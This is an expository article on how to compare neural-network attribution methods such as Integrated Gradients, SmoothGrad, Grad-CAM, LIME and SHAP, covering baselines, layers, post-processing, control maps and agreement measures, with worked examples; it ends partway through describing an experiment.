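# Comparing attribution methods by agreement, sharpness and noise across models and datasets

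## What attribution methods produce and which properties can be compared

An attribution method scores how much each part of an input, or each component of a model, contributes to one chosen output. The scores for a single input, laid out over pixels, words, layers or components, form an attribution map. Developers use these maps to look for faults in a model, and a doctor might use one to decide whether to trust a model's reading of a scan. Different methods often give different maps for the same prediction, so users have to choose a method.

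In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like. For one husky misclassified as a wolf, they made a map over patches of the photograph, with "wolf" as the chosen output, and the map highlighted the snow.

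For text, each cell of the map is a word. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, trained a network to predict what type of answer a question calls for. Given "how many townships have a population above 50?", the network predicted a number, and the method scored each word's contribution to that prediction. Over a set of questions, the scores mostly matched the rules a person would write, such as "how many" indicating a number. Oddly, the name "charles" also counted towards a yes/no answer.

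Sundararajan and colleagues define attribution formally. Let $F$ be the network's output for the chosen class, $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_n)$ the input, and $x'$ a baseline, meaning a reference input that represents absent information, such as a black image. An attribution is a list of numbers $(a_1, \ldots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to $F(x)$, relative to the baseline. Some methods leave the baseline implicit. Under this definition, an attribution map depends on the chosen output as well as the input, so a photograph of a cat and a dog has one map for "cat" and another for "dog".

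### How the main families work

The simplest family uses plain gradients. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear classifier, where the size of each pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives of the class score $S_c$:

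$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

One backward pass through the network computes the derivative of the class score with respect to every input value. A colour pixel has three derivatives, one per channel, and Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest absolute value.

A gradient measures how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly, which differs from how much the pixel contributed. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a function of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the plain-gradient method gives $x$ no credit, although $x$ is the only input that could have raised the output from 0 to 1.

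Their own method, Integrated Gradients, deals with this by collecting gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \times \int_{0}^{1} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the one-variable example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. Its average is one half, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full change in the output. In general, the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, which Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points along the line replaces the integral, and completeness can be used to check whether the steps are fine enough. They suggest a black baseline for images and a baseline of all-zero embeddings for text (an embedding is the list of numbers a network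 uses to represent a word).

SmoothGrad starts from a complaint about how gradient maps look. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, print the plain-gradient map of a gazelle photograph in which bright specks lie scattered over the picture. They suspected that the derivatives jump about over very short distances, and they moved an image by an amount too small for a person to notice to see if this was so. The classification stayed the same while the derivatives for a single pixel changed considerably. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image $n$ times, make a map each time, and average:

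$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{1}^{n} M_c\big(x + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Smilkov and colleagues settled on a $\sigma$ of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 samples. The same averaging works on top of other gradient methods, including Integrated Gradients. (An older variant, Guided Backpropagation, cleans up the map differently, by throwing away negative values at each ReLU on the backward pass.)

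Grad-CAM works further inside the network. A convolutional network, the standard design for images at the time, builds up grids called feature maps, each of which records how strongly some pattern is present at each place. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer and give each one a weight, namely the gradient of the class score $y^c$ averaged over the $Z$ cells of the grid. They then add up the weighted feature maps and drop whatever is negative:

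$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Grad-CAM's map is coarse, a 14×14 grid for the networks VGG and AlexNet that is then enlarged to the size of the image, but it separates classes well. On a photograph with a cat and a dog, the Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" covers the cat and the map for "boxer" covers the dog, whereas Guided Backpropagation gives nearly the same picture for both. At this resolution, Grad-CAM cannot show the stripes that identify the cat as a tiger cat.

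Perturbation methods only need to run the model on altered inputs, so they work without gradients. LIME, the method behind the husky map, divides a photograph into superpixels (connected patches of similar pixels) or a text into words. It greys out random subsets of the patches, or deletes random subsets of the words, and records the model's output each time. It then fits a linear model to these records, giving more weight to altered inputs that are close to the original, and uses the coefficients as the scores. Ribeiro and colleagues also cap the number of parts that can receive a score, commonly at ten, to keep the explanation understandable. This cap makes a LIME map sparse by construction, which matters for any comparison.

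SHAP rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the input features as the players. Let $N$ be the set of all $M$ features and $v(S)$ the output one would expect from the model on knowing only the features in a subset $S$. The score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M - |S| - 1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

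The score for feature $i$ is the average change in the expected output when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time. The scores and the output expected before any feature is known add up to the prediction. The number of feature subsets doubles with each additional feature, so computing the exact sum is infeasible for most inputs. Kernel SHAP estimates it with a weighted linear regression, as LIME does, but Lundberg and Lee derive the weights from the formula instead of picking them by hand.

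### Why the right map is usually unknown

The wolf classifier is unusual because Ribeiro and colleagues planted the snow themselves and so knew in advance what a good map should show. Nobody knows this for an ordinary network. If a map gives "charles" a high score in a yes/no question, the network may have learned a spurious pattern from its training data, or the method may have put the score in the wrong place, and the map looks the same either way. Sundararajan and colleagues report that they could think of no empirical test that distinguished between errors in the model, errors in the method, and side effects of feeding the network unnatural inputs, so they derived their method from axioms.

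Knowing the function completely does not always determine which attribution is correct. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$, where the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole rise to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller of the two along the straight line from baseline to input. A Shapley calculation gives each variable one half, because the output stays at 0 until both variables have been changed from their baseline values. Both calculations are correct, but they define "contribution" differently, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer seems "somewhat subjective".

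Early papers mostly judged attribution maps by eye because there was no ground truth to compare them with. Smilkov and colleagues give this reason and cite five earlier papers that did the same. They checked whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background, and whether, in a picture with a monkey and a spoon, the map for "monkey" fell mainly on the monkey. After inspecting 200 random images, they found SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those from plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. Guided Backpropagation gave the sharpest maps but was prone to fail on images with uniform backgrounds.

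A correct map of the wolf classifier would fail the first criterion because that model relied on the background, while a map that neatly outlined the husky would pass. Visual judgments also depend on how the map is drawn. Smilkov and colleagues themselves note that a few extreme values can leave a map almost entirely black unless they are capped, and that multiplying scores by pixel values can add edges from the photograph to a map that had none. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) observed that visual appeal had often guided the design of new methods, and warned that visual assessment alone can mislead.

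Early papers tested their attributions as well as inspecting them by eye. Simonyan and colleagues turned their maps into boxes around objects and entered them in a localisation contest, where the error was 46.4 per cent with five guesses per image. Selvaraju and colleagues ran similar tests and also showed their maps to people. Ribeiro and colleagues checked LIME on models simple enough to read, which used at most ten features for any input, and found that it recovered over 90 per cent of the features those models relied on. Each of these tests required information from outside the map, and the LIME result applies to small text classifiers whose workings were already known.

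*xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025), a survey of explanation methods for computer vision, reports that many studies still compare maps with images by eye, and that no numerical measure counts as an absolute standard. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) reviews 362 publications that introduce such measures. It also finds that ground truth is lacking, and that researchers often rely on a handful of examples.

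### Four kinds of property

The properties that people usually compare fall into four kinds, depending on what one needs besides the attribution map to measure them.

| What the measurement concerns | Properties | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| One map | Concentration, compactness, noise | The scores |
| Two maps | Agreement | Maps from two methods for the same model, input and output |
| A map and a marked region | Localisation | A region that someone has marked or planted as relevant |
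| A map and its model | Faithfulness, stability | The model itself, to run again |

Concentration is how much of a map's total score sits in a few cells. Compactness is how close together the high-scoring cells are. The everyday word "sharp" covers both, but a map can have one without the other, so a comparison should report sharpness as two numbers. Noise is variation between neighbouring cells that doesn't correspond to anything the model uses. Agreement is how similar the maps from two methods are. Localisation is how well the high scores fall inside the marked region. Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the model's output depends on. Stability is how little the map changes when a slight change to the input leaves the prediction unchanged.

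The first two kinds can be computed without knowing whether the map is right, which makes them easy to compute but limits the conclusions they can support. A program that ignores the model and paints the same bright spot in the middle of every picture produces highly concentrated and compact maps, and two copies of that program agree perfectly. Noise scores measure how much neighbouring cells differ, but whether that difference is truly noise depends on the model. Smilkov and colleagues left open the possibility that the scattered specks in a gradient map mark pixels that are central to the network's decision.

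Dembinsky and colleagues derive a similar ordering from the literature. They sort the published measures into 41 groups of similar methods and place each group on one of five levels, based on how much it depends on or interferes with the model and data. Thirteen groups need only the explanation and the raw input, and are "fully independent of the model". Another 13 need the model's outputs or internal activations, seven need altered inputs, and six need an altered model. The last two need a right answer known beforehand, which comes from specially built or annotated data or from a model that people can read. The most popular group, with 119 references, nonetheless relies on annotated and synthetic datasets, although Dembinsky and colleagues caution that human annotations tend to test whether a map looks plausible to people rather than whether it is faithful.

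The table omits clarity, meaning how easily people read a map correctly, because only a test on people can measure it. Ribeiro and colleagues ran such a test with the wolf classifier. Before seeing any maps, 12 of the 27 subjects named snow as something the classifier might be using, and 25 did after seeing them.

Three maps of 4×4 cells are small enough that the measures can be worked through by hand. Row numbers start at the top and column numbers start at the left.

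```
    Map A            Map B            Map C

 0  0  0  0       0  0  0  0       1  1  1  1
 0  4  4  0       0  4  0  4       1  1  1  1
 0  4  4  0       0  0  0  0       1  1  1  1
 0  0  0  0       0  4  0  4       1  1  1  1
```

Map A has the value 4 in the central 2×2 block and 0 elsewhere. Map B has the value 4 at row and column positions (2,2), (2,4), (4,2) and (4,4), and 0 elsewhere. Map C has the value 1 everywhere. No model produced these maps, so we can measure how concentrated they are and how well they agree, but not whether they are faithful.

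## Setting up a fair comparison

Two attribution maps of the same prediction can differ just because the methods used different outputs, layers or baselines. Such a difference is not evidence about the model or about which method is better. Much of the work in a fair comparison is therefore making six choices before measuring agreement or noise, and holding them constant across the methods: the decision the comparison is meant to inform, the output, the layer, the baseline, the hyperparameters and the post-processing.

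### The decision and the output

Whether a sharper map is worth having depends on the decision it will inform. A coarse map is enough for a developer who wants to know whether a classifier relies on the snow behind an animal, but a doctor who wants to see the edge of a small lesion needs a fine one.

Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, also start from what the user wants to know. "Why husky?" asks about one class, "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" asks about a contrast between two classes, and "Why dog?" asks about a whole group. A map that highlights the texture of the fur may help explain why the model chose husky over shih-tzu but not why it chose dog over cat. If one method explains a class and another explains a contrast, their maps should differ, so low agreement between them isn't evidence against either method.

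There is a less visible version of the same problem. A classifier first computes an unbounded score for each class, the logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. With only two classes, $A$ and $B$, the probability of $A$ and its gradient are

$$p_A = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_A - z_B)}}, \qquad \frac{\partial p_A}{\partial x_i} = p_A(1 - p_A)\left(\frac{\partial z_A}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial z_B}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

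where $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the logits. The gradient of the probability is thus the gradient of a contrast, multiplied by a factor that is the same for every pixel. Suppose a pixel affects the shih-tzu logit and leaves the husky logit alone. A gradient map of the husky logit gives that pixel zero, while a gradient map of the husky probability gives it a score. The common factor also falls from 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 to about 0.01 at 0.99, so raw scores from confident and unconfident predictions are not on the same scale.

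Researchers have not agreed on whether to use probabilities or logits. Elisha and colleagues compute their measures from probabilities, which they find easier to interpret. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind attribution methods, defines attribution on the logit. Either choice is defensible as long as every method in the comparison uses the same one.

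The images and the target class should also be the same for every method. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) recomputes every value in its comparison tables with the same images, resolution, target class, reference and fractions of altered pixels, because the scores change with these choices. Copying each method's score from the paper that introduced it therefore makes for a poor comparison.

### The layer

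Grad-CAM normally starts from the last convolutional layer, so it explains only the part of the network after it. Integrated Gradients normally starts from the pixels and explains the whole network. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) points out that Grad-CAM's task is much easier. Late layers already detect high-level features such as parts of objects, so a map made there should highlight roughly the right region.

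Rao and colleagues address this by splitting the network in two, $f_{\text{full}} = f_{\text{explain}} \circ f_{\text{pre}}$. The early layers $f_{\text{pre}}$ count as fixed preprocessing, and each method explains only $f_{\text{explain}}$, treating the output of the early layers as its input. Any method can then run at any layer. They ran every method at the input pixels, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer of VGG19 and ResNet-152, and checked the trends on five more convolutional networks.

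Each test image was a 2×2 grid of photographs from different classes, all of which the network had recognised on their own with at least 99 per cent confidence. The score was the share of positive attribution that fell in the quarter showing the class being explained, so a uniform map scores 0.25. When applied at the input pixels, Integrated Gradients and a simpler method that multiplies the gradient by the input did little better than that. At the last layer, both localised about as well as Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM did poorly everywhere except near the last layer, so much of its apparent advantage had come from where people applied it.

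Matching the layers did not remove every difference between methods. RISE, which scores pixels by hiding random parts of the image, performed poorly at every layer. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the network under fixed rules, did well at every layer, but only under some of its rules. The grid test is also limited because a network may really use features of a neighbouring photograph, so Rao and colleagues built a stricter test with disconnected inputs.

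Comparing all methods at the last convolutional layer also has drawbacks. The maps are coarse and leave most of the network unexplained, so a study that needs detail has to compare the methods separately at the pixels. Some methods also fail at this layer. In most of the seven networks, it feeds straight into an average over all positions, so every position gets the same gradient and a plain-gradient map is flat.

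Even with matched layers, a few example pictures can mislead, because whoever picks them may pick flattering ones. Rao and colleagues guard against this with aggregated maps. For each method, they sort all the maps by localisation score and split the list at fixed percentiles: the best 2 per cent, then 2–5, 5–50, 50–95 and 95–98, and the worst 2 per cent. They then average the maps within each of the six groups. The groups at the ends are small because the methods behaved consistently over most images and deviated in their best and worst cases. Beside the averages they print single examples, always the map at the median of its group. The groups show that RISE's maps localise well for about half the images and are noisy for the rest, which one good example would hide.

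Averaging works here because the target is always in the same quarter of the grid. Objects in ordinary photographs appear in different places, so their average would be a blur, but the same rule for choosing examples still applies.

### The baseline

Because Integrated Gradients multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline, a pixel that equals the baseline scores exactly zero, however much the model relies on it. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero. In medical images, this can hide signs of disease. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, give the example of pressure recordings from the oesophagus, where a disorder can show up as low values because pressure is missing.

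Geiger and colleagues kept the classifier and Integrated Gradients fixed and changed only the baseline, using pressure recordings, chest X-rays and brain MRI scans. Besides the usual baselines, they tried counterfactual ones, where a generative model produces a version of the patient's image without the signs of disease. Their figures below show the share of total attribution that fell outside the region marked as diseased, so lower is better.

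| Baseline | Pressure recordings | Chest X-rays | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| White | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Blurred copy of the image | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Random noise | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Average over 50 training images as baselines | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Counterfactual (diffusion model) | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Counterfactual (variational autoencoder) | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

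Among the five ordinary baselines, a different one performs best on each dataset. Sarpong and Commey say a black baseline is almost always wrong for images, yet it easily beat the other four on the MRI scans. Changing the method sometimes mattered less than changing the baseline. Guided Integrated Gradients, a variant that follows an adaptive path instead of a straight line, scored 0.85, 0.92 and 0.65, the same as plain Integrated Gradients with a black baseline. If a study gave one method a black baseline and another a blurred one, readers could easily mistake the effect of the baseline for a difference between methods.

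The counterfactual baselines did best or close to best throughout, but these figures measure localisation. Even the best of them left 60 per cent or more of the attribution outside the marked region. Geiger and colleagues also deleted a map's scores outside the marked region and replaced pixels in the order of the remaining scores. If the classifier relied on the marked region, its confidence should have dropped quickly, but it did not on any of the three datasets. Either the classifier uses information from elsewhere in the image or the altered images confuse it, and the experiment could not show which.

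That experiment is one of a group of tests that use the baseline a second time. A deletion test replaces the highest-scoring cells first and records how fast the output falls, and an insertion test adds them to an empty image and records how fast it rises. Both need a replacement value. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of methods on these tests is highly sensitive to that value, but Elisha and colleagues tried blur, noise and other replacements in their own tests and found the same trends each time. Because the evidence is divided, it is safer to run such a test with at least two replacement values and report whether the order of the methods stays the same.

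Shapley methods require a related choice about what it means for a feature to be absent, which Sarpong and Commey call the value function. This choice can change the Shapley values for the same prediction of the same model. For example, a credit model might use only income, $f(x) = x_1$, in data where a second column $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. The interventional value function replaces an absent feature with values from other people, ignoring what the remaining features imply about it, so the second column gets a score of zero. The conditional value function uses the expected output given the features that are present. Since $x_2$ reveals $x_1$ completely, the two columns then share the credit equally.

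### Hyperparameters

Most methods also have settings the user must choose, often with little guidance. *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) varied such settings one at a time on 1,735 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. It used two ordinary networks and two "robust" versions trained to resist tiny adversarial changes to the image, and kept only photographs that all four classified correctly.

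The problem is clearest with occlusion, which slides a square patch over the image and records how much the class score falls at each position. Bansal and colleagues made two images of a tennis ball on a black background, with the ball 19 pixels wide in one and 84 in the other. For the small ball, the highlighted area grew with the patch until it was larger than the ball. For the large ball, the map stayed blank at patch widths of 5, 17 and 29 pixels, because the patch never hid enough of the ball to lower the score noticeably. The right patch size depends on the size of the object, which the user does not usually know in advance.

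When a 53-pixel patch was made one pixel larger or smaller on the photographs, the maps looked almost identical, but the localisation error varied with a standard deviation of about 10 per cent of its mean. Averaged over all the settings tested, the standard deviation of that error was about 0.5 of its mean for ordinary networks and about 0.3 for robust ones. LIME often produced a different map when only the random seed changed.

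Some settings affect scores far more than others. With LIME, changing the number of superpixels moved the average insertion score 130.5 times as much as changing the seed did. The ratio is so large partly because Bansal and colleagues averaged over all the photographs before measuring the spread, which cancels much of the seed's effect on individual maps. This is also a reason to be wary of averages, because a method can have a steady score over a dataset and still give a user two different explanations of the same image on consecutive runs.

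A new method with carefully chosen settings tends to beat an old one left on its defaults. A fair comparison either leaves every method on its published defaults or tunes them all with the same effort, on images not used in the comparison. In either case, the study should run methods that involve randomness with several seeds and report the spread of the results.

### Post-processing

Papers often don't describe several of the steps that turn raw scores into a finished map. Suppose the red, green and blue values of a pixel score +2, −1 and −1. The scores sum to 0, their largest absolute value is 2, and their absolute values sum to 4. Depending on the rule for combining the three scores, the pixel counts as irrelevant or as one of the most important in the image.

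How a comparison treats negative values can also favour one method. Grad-CAM discards them, so its maps are not directly comparable with those of a method that keeps them. Rao and colleagues counted only positive attribution and suspect that this favoured LRP, whose successful settings suppress negative contributions during the backward pass. When they reduced that suppression, localisation at the pixels became poor.

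Capping extreme scores changes the measurements as well as how a map looks. Geiger and colleagues cap scores at the 99.9th percentile before measuring, which affects about 262 pixels in a 512×512 image. Capping lowers concentration by design, so every method needs the same cap or none. Splitting a map into "important" and "unimportant" areas at a threshold is even riskier. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) compares seven methods and reports that the choice of threshold alone can change their ranking.

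Resizing can make different maps agree. Of the three 4×4 maps in the previous section, one has a solid block in the middle, one has four separate points and one has equal scores everywhere. Shrinking each to 2×2 by averaging blocks of four cells produces the same map, with a 1 in every cell. Enlarging a 14×14 Grad-CAM map to fit a photograph gives neighbouring pixels nearly equal scores through interpolation, so the map has low noise whatever the model does.

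Smoothing can also raise agreement without making any map more accurate. Rao and colleagues blurred pixel-level maps from Integrated Gradients. With a blur 257 pixels wide on images 448 pixels wide, these maps localised better than Grad-CAM at the last layer, and the rank correlation between the two methods' localisation scores on VGG19 rose from 0.3 to 0.78. They suggest that the blur removes noise and leaves real signal, and they may be right. But smoothing can make maps of different models look alike. Bansal and colleagues found that as they averaged more samples in SmoothGrad, the maps for an ordinary ResNet became up to 1.4 times as similar to the plain-gradient maps for its robust counterpart.

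### A reporting checklist and a protocol for disagreements

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that use additive attribution methods, which divide a prediction into one score per feature.

| What the item specifies | What to report |
|---|---|
| The question | 1. The model and the exact output |
| | 2. What counts as a feature, and all post-processing |
| | 3. The baseline |
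| The method | 4. The value function, or how the method alters inputs |
| | 5. The path or the sampling scheme |
| | 6. Which axioms the method satisfies |
| | 7. Number of steps or samples, seeds and approximation error |
| The evidence | 8. Whether the map changes when the model or its training labels are randomised |
| | 9. At least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability |
| | 10. Known ways in which the method can fail in this setting |

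The checklist takes a few lines to complete. In one example, the model is a ResNet-50, the output is the logit of the predicted class, the features are pixels, and the baseline is a blurred copy of the image. Integrated Gradients takes 200 steps along a straight line, with an error below 1 per cent relative to a run with 2,000 steps. The checklist's two authors describe it as their own proposal. It has no item for the layer, so any comparison involving Grad-CAM has to add one.

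For the case where two methods give different maps, Sarpong and Commey set out four steps:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and score the same kind of feature.
2. Compare their value functions and baselines.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with many more steps or samples.
4. Only if everything matches so far, report that the methods disagree.

The protocol would reclassify many published disagreements as differences in what the methods measure. For example, a plain gradient and a Shapley value measure different quantities, so there is no reason to expect them to produce the same map.

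The four steps still do not rule out one kind of false disagreement. In the earlier example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, Integrated Gradients and a Shapley calculation divide the credit differently, although the output, features and baseline match and both calculations are exact. The results differ only because the two methods take different paths from baseline to input, but under the protocol this would count as a real disagreement. Elsewhere in the survey, Sarpong and Commey require methods to share a path and a way of altering inputs before treating their disagreement as information about the model. Step 2 should include both requirements.

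### Control maps

Every measure needs a baseline score, which can come from maps made without the model. If an attribution method scores no better than such a map, its score is not evidence that the method has found anything. Every comparison of image methods should include three control maps.

Random scores are the simplest control. They show what each measure gives with no information, such as 0.25 in the grid test or the curve from deleting pixels in random order. An edge detector, which marks abrupt changes in brightness, is a harder control because its output follows the outlines of objects and looks like an explanation. Some attribution methods come close to being edge detectors. Rao and colleagues found that most Grad-CAM-style methods, when applied at the pixels, seemed to highlight edges all over the grid whichever class they were explaining. A fixed spot in the centre controls for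 photographers' tendency to put the subject in the middle. On such images, the spot can localise well without using the image or the model.

A map of image brightness can serve as a fourth control and is easy to compute. *Feature salience* (2026) found that lightening images raised the importance scores it examined and darkening lowered them, for every method except one in some settings. In a companion experiment with watermarks, inverting the colour encoding reversed the behaviour of most methods. A feature's usefulness for the task also mattered, but less than how much the feature stood out.

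Control maps should go through the same post-processing as the real ones. For example, a Grad-CAM map enlarged from a 7×7 grid should be compared with random scores enlarged from the same grid, not with random scores on single pixels, which are far less smooth.

### A sample specification

The specification below is for a small hypothetical study. The study explains the logit of one class, because explaining the difference between two classes' logits could cancel evidence the developers are looking for. For example, snow that counts equally towards husky and malamute would vanish from a map of husky against malamute. The study sets negative scores to zero for all methods because Grad-CAM already does so. Grad-CAM also has no baseline, so it cannot pass step 2 of the protocol, and the study should describe its differences from the other methods as differences of definition. The same caution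 applies to Integrated Gradients and occlusion, which share a baseline but not a path.

| Choice | Setting |
|---|---|
| Decision | Choose one method for developers who check whether a classifier relies on something outside the object or the diseased area |
| Methods | Integrated Gradients; Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad averaging; Grad-CAM; occlusion |
| Datasets | ImageNet photographs with boxes around objects; chest X-rays of collapsed lungs with marked regions |
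| Models | VGG19, ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet, with separate training on each dataset (six networks in all) |
| Images | A random 200 per dataset, from those that all three networks classify correctly; 224×224 pixels |
| Output | Logit of the predicted class |
| Layer | Main comparison: all four methods at the last 7×7 layer. Separate comparison: all except Grad-CAM at the pixels |
| Baseline | Blurred copy of the image; at the 7×7 layer, the values that the network computes there for the blurred copy. Full repeat with a black image |
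| Hyperparameters | Integrated Gradients: 200 steps on a straight line. SmoothGrad: 50 samples, noise at 15 per cent of the pixel range, five seeds. Occlusion: one cell at the 7×7 layer; at the pixels, a 32×32 patch in steps of 16, with repeats at 24×24 and 40×40 |
| Approximation error | Repeat Integrated Gradients with 2,000 steps on 20 images per network; add steps if the scores differ by more than 1 per cent |
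| Post-processing | Sum over channels, set negative values to zero, divide by the total; no capping, smoothing or resizing before measurement |
| Control maps | Random scores, edge detector, fixed centre and brightness, at the same resolution and with the same post-processing |
| Example pictures | For each method, the maps at the 1st, 25th, 50th, 75th and 99th percentiles of localisation score |

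## Measuring agreement between methods

Two maps of the same prediction can highlight the same features but rank them differently, or give one feature opposite signs. Whether such a difference matters depends on what information people take from a map. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

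The interviewees cared most about the set of top features, typically the first five to ten. Nineteen also looked at whether a feature counted for or against the prediction, 18 at the order of the top features, and 16 at the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score in a loan decision. All but one thought raw scores from different methods were not directly comparable, so they did not count a difference in scores alone as disagreement.

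### Six measures

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Let $T_a$ and $T_b$ be the $k$ features with the largest scores in maps $a$ and $b$, ignoring signs. Feature agreement is the share of these features that the two maps have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|T_a \cap T_b|}{k}$$

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both maps. Sign agreement counts it only if it has the same sign, and signed rank agreement only if both position and sign match. The other two measures do not use $k$ and work on any set of features the user chooses. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, which runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both maps put in the same order.

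Suppose two methods explain the same loan decision. Method $a$ gives income +5, debt −4, age +2 and postcode +1. Method $b$ gives income +3, debt −1, age −2 and postcode +0.5. With $k = 3$, the six measures have the following values.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Both maps have income, debt and age in the top three | 1 |
| Sign agreement | The signs match for income and debt | 0.67 |
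| Rank agreement | Only income has the same position | 0.33 |
| Signed rank agreement | Only income matches in both respects | 0.33 |
| Rank correlation | Debt and age swap places | 0.8 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Five of the six pairs have the same order | 0.83 |

Rank agreement is especially strict. If two methods selected the same top $k$ features in the same order, except that one method put the other's first feature last, every feature would have a different rank and rank agreement would be 0.

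Pearson correlation compares the scores themselves rather than their ranks. The scores (100, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3) and (100, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) have a Pearson correlation of almost 1 because the first feature dominates, but a rank correlation of only 0.2. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the opposite case, with a Pearson correlation of −0.83 and a rank correlation of 1, which can happen because ranking by magnitude ignores signs. A study that reports only one of the two coefficients can miss a disagreement that the other would reveal.

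### Correcting for chance

The toy maps from the first section show why raw agreement can mislead. Map A has a block of four high cells in the middle of a 4×4 grid, and map B has four separate high cells. They share only the cell in row 2, column 2, so their feature agreement at $k = 4$ is 0.25.

Two unrelated maps would agree just as much on average. If the top $k$ cells of one map are chosen at random from all $d$ cells, each of the other map's top $k$ cells has a probability of $k/d$ of being among them. The expected number of shared cells is therefore $k \times k/d$, and the expected feature agreement is $k/d$, which here is 4/16 = 0.25. A single pair can differ greatly from this average. Unrelated maps on this grid share at least two of their top four cells 24 per cent of the time, so a study has to average over many inputs.

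The usual correction rescales the result so that chance gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1:

$$\text{corrected agreement} = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

The corrected feature agreement between A and B is 0, and so is their Pearson correlation. Both maps have a mean of 1, so high cells are 3 above the mean and low cells are 1 below it. The products of the deviations are 9 for the shared high cell, −3 for each of the six cells that are high in only one map, and 1 for each of the nine cells that are low in both, which sum to 9 − 18 + 9 = 0. When both maps have $k$ equal high scores and zeros elsewhere, the Pearson correlation always equals the corrected feature agreement.

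Map C has the same score in every cell, so it has no top four cells and its Pearson correlation with any other map is undefined. A program that broke the ties by taking the bottom row would report a feature agreement of 0.5 with B and 0 with A, but both values would be meaningless. Ties are common when a study sets negative scores to zero, so the program should break them at random.

The same reasoning gives a chance level for the other measures. An unrelated map has the same feature at any one of the $k$ positions with probability $1/d$, so the expected rank agreement is $1/d$ for any $k$. Random signs halve the expected values of the measures that require matching signs. On average, unrelated rankings have a rank correlation of 0 and put half of all pairs in the same order.

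These formulas assume that unrelated maps scatter their top cells evenly, but the top cells of image maps often cluster near the centre. A stricter baseline for images is the agreement between one method's map of a photograph and the other method's map of a different photograph. That agreement reflects general tendencies of the methods and the dataset rather than the particular prediction.

### What Krishna and colleagues measured

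Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input, which multiplies each gradient by the input value. They applied these methods to models trained on four datasets. COMPAS describes criminal defendants by seven features, and German Credit describes loan applicants by 20. The other two datasets contain news texts, which average 44 words, and photographs. For the methods that rely on sampling, they increased the number of samples until adding more made little difference.

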